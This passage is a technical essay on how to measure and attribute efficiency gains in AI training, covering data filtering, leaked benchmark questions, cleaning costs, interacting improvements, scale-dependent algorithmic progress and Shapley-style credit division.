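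Even at a fixed model size, the token ratio can exaggerate the gain from better data. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with N parameters can't get below a loss of E + A/N^α, however many tokens it trains on. If the target loss is close to that limit, the model may need 50 times as many tokens from the worse dataset. A developer who had only that dataset would train a larger model instead and reach the target with much less compute. A fair comparison therefore uses the best model size for each dataset at each budget.

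### How large the gains are

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports one of the most thorough comparisons of this kind, with more than 500 models trained on 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP each. Its filter ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from benchmarks, after pages that overlap with the test questions are removed. On an average of ten benchmarks, the gain was 2.1× over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7× over the pool the filter selected from, which implies that the DCLM filter itself was worth about 2.2×. The pool had already passed RefinedWeb's rules, so the gain over a raw crawl would probably be larger.

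Some of the 2.1× gain comes from choosing text that resembles the ten benchmarks used for testing. The filter still did at least as well as the baselines when it targeted 39 other benchmarks, so the gain doesn't come only from matching particular benchmarks. But models trained on text selected for the ten benchmarks lost some of their broader abilities.

The measured gain from filtering depends on the test, and FineWeb-Edu is an extreme example. A 1.71-billion-parameter model reached 33.6% on MMLU after training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, but needed 350 billion tokens of ordinary FineWeb to reach about 33%. That is a gain of roughly 9×, although both scores are close to guessing. On broad web text and forum posts, the FineWeb model generally had the lower loss, so by that measure filtering made the data worse and the gain is less than 1×.

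| Comparison | Measure | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| C4 without repeated passages, against C4 | Loss on other text | about 1.08× |
| FineWeb-Edu, against FineWeb | MMLU | about 9× |
| FineWeb-Edu, against FineWeb | Loss on broad web text | below 1× |
| DCLM-Baseline, against FineWeb-Edu | Core and MMLU | above 2× |
| DCLM-Baseline, against its lightly filtered pool | Ten benchmarks | about 2.2× |
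| Benchmark-targeted filter, against DCLM-Baseline | Ten benchmarks | 2.1× |

The 6.6-fold saving over Llama 3 8B isn't in the table because the two models differ in more than their data. Li and colleagues' model scored slightly lower on MMLU, with 63.7% against 66.2%, and was relatively weak at code and mathematics. Meta also trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than is efficient for its size. The last few trillion tokens probably improved it only a little, so any efficient recipe would look good in comparison.

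Recent gains are still large in individual subjects. In *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.2 on a test of competition mathematics after 300 billion tokens of training that included the paper's dataset. This was 9.6 points more than with the next-best open mathematics dataset in the comparison.

Data choices can also outweigh changes to the model. All 64 models in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) use the same high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. The paper justifies this choice with results from Su and colleagues, in which average scores range from 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu to 60.1 with that part of Nemotron-CC. This 6.9-point difference is larger than the gain from the new model component under study, so an experimenter who changed both at once could easily credit the component with a gain that came from the data.

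### When good text runs out

Strict filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Su and colleagues estimate that about 80% of DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu consists of near-duplicates, which leaves about 1 trillion unique tokens in the first and 0.2 trillion in the second. By comparison, Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion unique tokens and 1.9 trillion rephrased ones. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU but by only 0.5 points on average across benchmarks.

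Some repetition does little harm. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), as cited by Su and colleagues, found that returns diminish after about four passes over the same data. Repeating good text can even beat adding worse text. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), 350-million-parameter models learned more from 3.6 passes over 28 billion tokens of densely informative German text than from one pass over 100 billion more varied tokens.

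How much data to filter out depends on the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this with models that match images to captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a standard filter kept the best 10%. When training used 128 million examples, including repeats, the filtered set beat the whole pool by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million examples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool was better.

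Goyal and colleagues explain this with a half-life. In their formula, the value of the next example is proportional to a quality parameter b, which shrinks each time the model sees the same example:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

If good examples start out twice as useful for training as poor ones (twice the b), and their usefulness halves after τ repeats, then by that point a good example is no more useful than a poor one the model has never seen. From then on, loosening the filter is better than repeating the good examples again.

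For language models, the best share of the data pool to keep grows with training compute, even before any text repeats. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that keeping the top 3% works best at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30% at 10²³ FLOP. If the share follows a power law between these points, it should be about 12% at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Li and colleagues, who used a different classifier at that scale, found that keeping 10% worked better than 15% or 20%.

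In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained many models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute and at least 330 million parameters. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

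A model with 1 billion parameters began to do better on unfiltered text than on text selected by RefinedWeb's filter after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that the crossover for all 240 trillion tokens would come near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. That projection is very uncertain because it extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller. With any amount of compute available today, the result still favours filtering.

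The gain from a fixed filter therefore depends on scale, and a strict filter that saves a lot in a small experiment may save little or nothing in a very large run. Developers with small budgets can filter strictly. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that had 16.2 trillion candidate tokens, far more than it had the compute to use. The team tightened its filter and kept the most difficult text for the end of training.

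### Leaked test questions

Test material that leaks into the training text makes a dataset look better than it is, on both loss and benchmarks. Lee and colleagues found near-copies of 4.6% of C4's validation examples in its training set. Transformer-XL, an older model, had a perplexity (e raised to the loss) of 10.1 on test sentences with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 on those without.

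Leaked test questions don't seem to explain DCLM-Baseline's results. Li and colleagues deleted the passages that matched questions and answers from two benchmarks, then trained a new model. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 77.9% to 78.4%. But matching strings of text misses reworded questions. According to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training on reworded questions also raises scores on other questions from the same benchmark, though not on related benchmarks. Su and colleagues did not remove test questions from Nemotron-CC.

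Newer models are more concerning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes base models that, after answering a test question, wrote out the test's next questions in order, with answers. One model reproduced the test's misspelling "examble". The paper proposes a stricter score that counts every question with a detected leak as wrong.

Small leaks can produce large errors in a compute-equivalent gain. If each doubling of compute adds 4 MMLU points, a leak that adds 5 points would look like a 2.4× improvement in the data.

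### The compute spent on cleaning

Cleaning data takes compute too, and most published gains leave it out. If cleaning costs K FLOP and m training runs share the result, then

net gain = C_old / (C_new + K/m)

where C_old and C_new are the training compute needed with the old and new data. Suppose better data cuts a run from 10²³ to 5 × 10²² FLOP, but cleaning takes another 5 × 10²². A developer who uses the data once saves nothing. If ten runs share the cost, the net gain is 1.8×.

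Deduplication and fastText take little compute, but larger classifiers take a lot. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 H100-hours to rate FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues give a figure of 7,300 H100-hours for training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens, so the rating took almost as much compute as that run, but would take less than a tenth of the compute needed to train the same model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The experiments behind a dataset can take far more compute than the final filtering. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to choose their methods, which took about 80,000 H100-hours.

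Rephrasing takes even more compute, because a language model has to read and rewrite every page. *DataOrchestra* (2026) counts the FLOP of every language-model pass over the data, including the passes that decide how to edit each piece. The same method can be applied to Nemotron-CC, whose 12-billion-parameter rephrasing model read about 2.7 trillion tokens, counting good pages once for each of the five ways of rewriting them, and wrote about 1.9 trillion. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is roughly 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This is more than twice the compute for training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, but only 15% of the compute for training it on 15 trillion. NVIDIA has released the dataset, so other developers can use it without repeating the rephrasing.

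## When separate gains multiply and when they do not

Multiplying a 2× gain from better chips by a 2× gain from cleaner text gives the right total only if the text saves the same share of FLOP on either chip and the chip gives the same discount with either text. In general, two improvements A and B multiply cleanly when

cost with neither / cost with A alone = cost with B alone / cost with both

The left side is the gain from A without B, and the right side is the gain from A with B. Chips and data nearly meet this condition, because a model learns much the same from a given text whichever chip does the arithmetic.

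The terms of the cost identity always multiply exactly because they all describe a single run. Mistakes arise when analysts multiply gains from separate experiments, each with its own chips, text and model design.

### Overlaps, bottlenecks and dependencies

Two improvements overlap when they remove the same waste. Suppose 40 billion of a dataset's 100 billion tokens are useless for training. Two filters each remove 30 billion of these, including 20 billion that both remove. Either filter alone makes training 1.43 times cheaper, so multiplying the gains would give 2.04× for the pair. But together they remove only 40 billion tokens, so the actual gain is 1.67×.

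A gain can also move the bottleneck. Suppose the arithmetic in a training step takes 80 milliseconds and communication takes 50, and the chips do both at once. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed cuts the step from 80 milliseconds to 50, a gain of 1.6×. A kernel that halves the arithmetic time gives the same 1.6× on the old chip but nothing on the new one, where communication still takes 50 milliseconds. Doubling the speed of the links between chips gives no benefit with the old chip but a gain of 1.25× with the new one.

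The limit is less strict when the parts of a job run one after another instead of at the same time. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part makes further gains in that part worth less and gains in the rest worth more.

Some gains appear only when another improvement is also made. For example, a mixture-of-experts model might need half the FLOP of a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token), but have to send tokens between chips that hold different experts. If its utilisation over slow links is 20%, against 40% for the dense model, training takes just as long. Faster links alone might raise the dense model's utilisation only to 42%. If they raise the mixture-of-experts model's to 36%, it trains 1.8 times as fast as it did over slow links.

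| Illustrative pair | One alone | Other alone | Product | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters that remove some of the same junk | 1.43× | 1.43× | 2.04× | 1.67× |
| Faster chip and faster kernel, same links | 1.6× | 1.6× | 2.56× | 1.6× |
| Sparse experts and faster links | 1× | 1.05× | 1.05× | 1.8× |

The error can change direction if the experimenter removes parts instead of adding them. Compared with the sparse model on fast links, training takes 1.8 times as long if the links are slow and 1.7 times as long if the model is dense. Multiplying those gives 3.1×, far more than the 1.8× speedup from both changes together.

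### Removing one component, then all of them

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, retuned the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Four of the modern components gave these gains:

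- SwiGLU, a newer formula for the nonlinear step inside each layer: 1.17×.
- Rotary encoding, a way of telling the model where each token stands in the text: 1.44×.
- Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main computation instead of after it: 1.87×.
- A smoother schedule for lowering the learning rate during training: less than 1.05×.

A small extra gain from a simpler rescaling formula brings the product to 3.55×. But when they reverted all the components at once, the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one. Part of the gap comes from a difference in method, because the 1.33× is based on curves fitted across many model sizes, while the one-at-a-time tests compared single training runs. Comparing single runs here too gives 2.7×, which is still below the product.

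Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the original Model T because the rest of the car no longer suits it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved. They point to Adam, a training algorithm that helps Transformers, although most of the best LSTMs used other algorithms. A developer therefore can't estimate the total gain from a new recipe by multiplying ablation results.

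### Gains that grow with compute

Interactions of this kind make the measured total smaller, and Gundlach and colleagues could explain far less progress than an earlier study had estimated. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 76-fold reduction, even after adding estimates from other papers for better datasets, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models.

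To find out whether some gains grow with the size of the run, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on C4, with the same tokeniser and 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. Their Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted the reducible loss as a × C^(−b), which gave these exponents:

| Design | Exponent b |
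|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with the four older components | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

A larger exponent means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. If the old method has exponent p and the new one q, then the compute-equivalent gain at compute C is

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

If two architectures' scaling curves have equal exponents, the gain from switching between them is the same at every scale. Between the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the gain grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, or about 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in C. At the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the gain is 7.9×. The 352× gain from switching to the older style of Transformer is extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

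The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the components that differ between them provide about the same gain in a large run as in a small one. Replacing Adam with a simpler training algorithm also left the exponent nearly unchanged.

### Rebalancing parameters and text

Developers achieved the other large scale-dependent gain without any new component, by changing how they divided a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Under the law Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the tokens. Under the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, the developer should use about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

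The two rules diverge as budgets grow. At 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 222 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's formula gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's formula predicts a reducible loss of 0.43 for the larger model, with 0.06 from its limited parameter count and 0.37 from its limited training text, so adding parameters would barely help. The smaller model balances the two better, with 0.14 from parameters and 0.17 from text, for a total of 0.31.

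Gundlach and colleagues treat Hoffmann's formula as exact and calculate how much compute the balanced split would need to match Kaplan's. Their equation gives the following gains:

| Training compute under Kaplan's rule | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |

These figures probably overstate what developers gained in practice, because not everyone followed Kaplan's rule. At Gopher's budget of 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, the equation gives a gain of 13×. But Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and following the rule would have meant more than 700 billion. Putting Gopher's actual parameters and tokens into Hoffmann's formula gives a gain of only about 4×.

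### How far the extrapolation reaches

The LSTM comparison is weakest in how far it extrapolates from its experiments. The largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the paper's first version, extends the result to 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Over that distance, small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their 3,360× estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of their paper put the total at 6,930×. They also concede that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years learning how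 to scale Transformers but published little on scaling LSTMs.

The share of the gain from the two scale-dependent changes is much more stable than the total gain. Those changes made up most of the gain in every sensitivity test. The rebalancing estimate also doesn't depend on the small runs, because it comes from Hoffmann's formula.

Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of about 2× for mixture-of-experts models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought, cites one paper that puts the gain at 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain rises with compute.

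A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests why comparisons might understate the gain from mixture-of-experts models. Citing a 2025 paper, the reader estimates that a model with one in eight experts active has a 3× gain over a dense model, but needs three times as many tokens per active parameter to be compute-optimal. An experiment that gives both models the dense model's ratio of tokens to parameters would miss part of the gain, and a developer short of good text might miss it too.

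### When more compute looks like better methods

If a method's gain grows with scale, a developer can buy more chips, change nothing else, and appear to have made algorithmic progress. With the fitted exponents, doubling a Transformer's training compute is equivalent to multiplying an LSTM's by 2.6. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the reference would credit a factor of 2 to compute and the remaining factor of 1.3 to better methods, even though the methods had not changed. Cheaper chips have the same effect if the developer spends the saving on a larger run.

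The choice of reference can determine whether there is any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with steadily growing compute. Their efficiency gain rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise when measured against dense Transformers, over which they have an assumed constant gain of 2×. Buying more chips can also make a method look worse. Mohri and colleagues found that the gain from a strict data filter shrinks in larger runs.

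Forethought uses an earlier version of the results to estimate how much of past progress depended on growing compute. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

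Forethought concludes that a limit on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, because methods would improve more slowly under the limit. It also concludes that a plan to let training runs grow while holding back new methods would probably fail. At large scale, even a crude version of a good method is obviously better than the old one, so researchers would need less skill to find it.

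The implications for future progress at constant compute are less clear. Past progress was slower than it looked, which is a reason to expect less in future. But today's compute budgets may let researchers find methods that nobody could have found at smaller scales, in which case the past is a poor guide. Forethought also points out that the measurements cover only pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning seems to work poorly on small models, which suggests that its gains grow with scale, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

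Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the bias towards large scale may result from growing budgets. Researchers who expect more compute next year look for methods that make good use of it, and have little reason to look for ones that only help small runs. If compute stopped growing, they might turn to methods for small runs, and progress at constant compute could be faster than the historical record suggests.

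### Cheaper compute and the supply of new methods

Compute also affects which methods researchers discover. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. When FLOP get cheaper, a fixed budget pays for more experiments, which may lead to better methods. Gains from chips and methods are then linked over time, even if they multiply in any single run.

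Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this link. If A is the efficiency of current methods and E is experimental compute, then

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives deduplication and the rebalancing of parameters and text as examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up.

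Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Growth is steady only when the top and bottom of that fraction rise at the same rate, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, effective compute grows 1 + λ/β times as fast. Halving that rate would then also halve the growth rate of effective compute. An analyst who assumed that methods improve at a rate independent of compute would predict a smaller slowdown.

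In the model, only experimental compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which researchers' labour makes up about two thirds of the research input and λ/β is 0.95. With those values, chips that deliver 35% more FLOP per dollar each year would eventually improve methods by about 10% a year, with budgets and staff unchanged. If compute were the only input, the same λ/β would give 33% a year. In both cases, better chips save more in total than the fall in the price of a FLOP alone would.

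The evidence for this feedback is thin. Whitfill and colleagues checked a different part of their model, the link between training compute and the length of tasks an AI system can complete. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay the same and compute varies, that link was close to a power law. The check doesn't show whether more experiments produce better methods.

The kind of experiment researchers need also matters. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute, on a scale where zero means it can't. Counting raw compute gives 2.58, which means labour can replace it easily, but counting experiments close to the scale of the largest models gives about zero. If researchers need experiments that large, each one gets more expensive as frontier models grow, and cheaper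 FLOP may pay for bigger experiments but not more of them. Scale-dependent gains make it more likely that researchers need large experiments, because a small test can miss those gains.

However, published innovations have often needed little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight H100s. Nine needed negligible FLOP, though some of these needed many chips, since researchers can't use a single server to test a way of splitting a model across a large cluster.

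The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. So the Transformer, the innovation with the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, took little compute to discover. Most of its value came later, when developers trained much larger models with it.

Among innovations with a measurable number of FLOP, the compute required grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. Barnett leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at the leading companies, so finding these methods took more compute than the estimates include. Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer.

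AI systems now do some of the research themselves, so compute can supply labour as well as experiments. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speedup depended on having more compute for experiments. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining what drives the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster.

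## Methods for dividing the credit

When improvements interact, multiplying their separate gains gives the wrong total, and analysts must decide how to assign the credit for the interaction. Because there are several ways to do this, analysts who agree on every measurement can still report different contributions from chips, kernels and data.

### One example, eight combinations

Suppose training a model to a fixed capability costs $24 million. New chips alone make it 2 times cheaper, new kernels alone 1.5 times and new data alone 2 times. Chips and kernels together give 4×, not 3×, and all three changes give 8×. The data saves the same proportion in every case, which fixes the cost of all eight combinations:

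| Chips | Kernels | Data | Cost ($ million) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 24 | 1× |
| New | Old | Old | 12 | 2× |
| Old | New | Old | 16 | 1.5× |
| Old | Old | New | 12 | 2× |
| New | New | Old | 6 | 4× |
| New | Old | New | 6 | 4× |
| Old | New | New | 8 | 3× |
| New | New | New | 3 | 8× |

Chips and kernels interact here because the old kernels can't keep the new chips busy. Suppose the new chips have 2.67 times the peak FLOP per dollar of the old ones. The old kernels reach 30% utilisation on the old chips but only 22.5% on the new ones, so the developer gets 2 times the useful FLOP per dollar instead of 2.67 times. The new kernels reach 45% on both chips.

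A full grid like this one measures every interaction, which no other method does. But the number of combinations doubles with each added change, so ten changes need 1,024 combinations. Some may be impossible. For example, the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, and FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on a B200.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) describes a swap of this kind with SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Solvers from 1996 to 2003 ran on a 2019 computer, and solvers from 2016 and 2019 ran on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem. The problems had to be easy enough for the old solvers and the old computer but hard enough to show a difference between the two pairings. A grid of training runs has the same difficulty, because even the worst combination must be able to reach the target capability.

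### Adding, removing and following history

The cheapest method adds one change at a time to the old system. In the example, it credits chips with 2×, kernels with 1.5× and data with 2×, which multiply to 6×. The full gain is larger by a factor of 1.33 because of the interaction between chips and kernels, which goes unmeasured because no run includes both changes.

Removing one change at a time from the new system has the opposite fault. Going back to the old chips raises the cost from $3 million to $8 million, so this method credits the chips with a 2.67× reduction. It credits the kernels and the data with 2× each. Multiplied together, these come to 10.67×, which is too high because chips and kernels each receive full credit for a gain that needs both.

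When improvements overlap, such as two filters that remove the same junk, the errors reverse, so adding overstates the total and removing understates it. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, for example, the individual gains, including the one from switching from the LSTM, multiply to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×.

Gundlach and colleagues shrink the gains from the smaller changes to fit the total, keeping the logarithms of those gains in the same proportions. This is convenient, but it can spread the effect of an interaction to factors that had no part in it. Applying this method to the removal figures in the example would cut the gain from cleaner data from 2× to 1.84×, although cleaner data gives exactly 2× in every combination.

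Chaining the changes in historical order avoids the mismatch. Each change gets credit for the gain it made when developers adopted it, and the gains always multiply to the measured total. The kernels get 2× if the chips came first, but if the kernels came first, they get 1.5× and the chips get 2.67×. The dates determine the credit, even if the developer could just as easily have made the changes in the other order.

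Each factor's measured share also depends on the starting date. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach analysed the successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun, using AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each one. The total speedup was roughly 30×, of which only a factor of about 1.1× came from anything other than fewer FLOP. But the starting program already had fused kernels and FlashAttention, so the analysis excludes kernel gains from before 2024. Gundlach also had an AI model assign each record to a single category, such as architecture or optimiser, although many records combined several changes.

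Each method suits a different decision. A developer considering a kernel project should expect a 2× gain if they already own the new chips, or 1.5× if they will keep the old ones for another year.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley decomposition treats all orders alike. With three changes there are six:

| Order | Chips | Kernels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, kernels, data | 2× | 2× | 2× |
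| Chips, data, kernels | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Data, chips, kernels | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Kernels, chips, data | 2.67× | 1.5× | 2× |
| Kernels, data, chips | 2.67× | 1.5× | 2× |
| Data, kernels, chips | 2.67× | 1.5× | 2× |

Averaging the logarithms in each column and converting back gives

chips = √(2 × 2.67) = 2.31×

kernels = √(2 × 1.5) = 1.73×

data = 2×

These multiply to 8×. A quicker way to get the same result is to write the total as 2 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.33 and give chips and kernels each the square root of 1.33.

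Anyone with the same equipment could check the costs of the eight combinations. The figures of 2.31× and 1.73× also depend on the convention of weighting every order equally. No experiment can establish 1.73× as the kernels' true contribution, and no single run in the example produces that gain. The data's 2× doesn't depend on the convention because it is the same in all six orders.

How analysts group the changes is another convention. Suppose the new kernels consist of an attention kernel and a communication kernel, and the extra 1.33× needs both of them as well as the new chips. If the analyst lists the two kernels separately, the extra 1.33× is split three ways, and the chips and each kernel are credited with its cube root. The chips' credit falls from 2.31× to 2.20× and the kernels' combined credit rises to 1.82×, although the runs are the same.

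The analyst also has to choose which quantity to divide. Averaging dollar savings over the six orders, instead of logarithms, splits the $21 million saving into $8.3 million for chips, $5.3 million for kernels and $7.3 million for data. These shares are 40%, 25% and 35%, compared with 40%, 26% and 33% using logarithms. The difference is small here but can be much larger in other cases. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, divides improvements in predictive performance rather than the logarithm of compute, so its shares are not shares of a cost reduction.

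In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use a Shapley calculation to answer a different question, why 809 models have different benchmark scores. They find that progress shared by all developers accounts for only 3% to 10% of the variation, depending on the sample, even though it cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold. Training compute varied much more, by a factor of 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the models, so it dominated the variation in scores.

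### The remainder called progress

In growth accounting, an analyst divides the total gain by the contribution of each measured input and attributes the remainder to progress. In the example, an analyst who knows only the 8× total and the new chips' price and peak speed would divide by 2.67 and report 3× from better software. An analyst who had timed the new chips with the old kernels would divide by 2 and report 4×. Both remainders combine the gains from kernels and data.

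The method comes from economics, where Robert Solow gave it a theoretical foundation in 1957. Its basic equation is

growth of productivity = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Economists call the left-hand side the Solow residual because they calculate it from the other terms instead of observing it directly.

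Abramovitz had made a similar calculation a year earlier in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (1956). Output per person roughly quadrupled between the 1870s and the decade centred on 1949, while combined labour and capital per person rose only 14%, so productivity must have risen about 3.5-fold. When he weighted labour and capital by their values in the 1870s instead of the 1920s, combined inputs rose 44% and productivity rose 2.75-fold. He called the growth that inputs did not explain "some sort of measure of our ignorance". It included any benefit from education, health and research that the usual measures of labour and capital missed, and any gain from producing on a larger scale.

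*Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* explains that the residual measures a pure improvement in technology only under competition and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). Tests show that many industries don't meet these conditions. AI has a similar problem when gains depend on scale, because a larger training run can increase the residual without any new invention.

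Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues build a remainder of this kind into a scaling law. They multiply each model's parameters and training tokens by factors that grow exponentially with its publication date. Any improvement over time that doesn't come from a larger model or dataset then counts as algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that their formula can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of text. They also found it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets, because both came at the same time.

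Attributing whatever is left over to one cause can be unreliable, even in a simple calculation. Gundlach compares the largest version of GPT-2, which cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, with a replication by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that cost $672 in 2024. He divides the cost reduction by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer FLOP, and attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 to better utilisation.

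The threefold FLOP saving assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on its text ten times. With 20 passes, the saving would double and the remainder would almost vanish. Gundlach rejects higher numbers such as 20 partly because they push the remainder below 1, which he considers nonsensical. But if he chooses an input partly to keep the remainder plausible, the remainder is no longer independent evidence of how much utilisation improved.

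The hardware factor also has a problem, because Gundlach compares a speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, about twice its dense 16-bit peak, with the 16-bit speed of an older TPU. At equal precision, the hardware gain would be about 5.5× and the remainder about 4×. An error in a measured input carries over into the remainder and can't be detected from the result.

### Counting one gain twice

Steven Byrnes gives two examples of double counting in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In one, a company runs its chips at 60% utilisation and then buys more. The larger cluster strains the links between chips, so utilisation drops to 40% until clever programming brings it back to 60%. The engineers might reasonably call their work a 1.5× improvement.

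If the company doubled its chips, useful arithmetic per second rose by 2 × 40/60 = 1.33× before the repair and by 2× after it. Crediting the purchase with 2× and the engineers with 1.5× takes the larger figure for each and gives 3×, which is too high. Crediting them with 1.33× and 1.5× gives the correct total of 2×, as does crediting them with 2× and 1×. Byrnes prefers to put the whole gain under "more compute", but that is a convention.

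Neither split matters much for the cost of a given capability. Twice the chips cost twice as much and do twice the useful work, so each useful FLOP costs the same as before. The engineers kept that cost from rising, which is valuable but doesn't count as a reduction.

Byrnes's other example is a new chip that supports lower-precision arithmetic. Staff rework the training method so that the model tolerates the rounding, and the price of training falls by a factor of 1.3. For this part of the saving, the four combinations are:

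| | Old numerics | New numerics |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1× | 1× |
| New chip | 1× | 1.3× |

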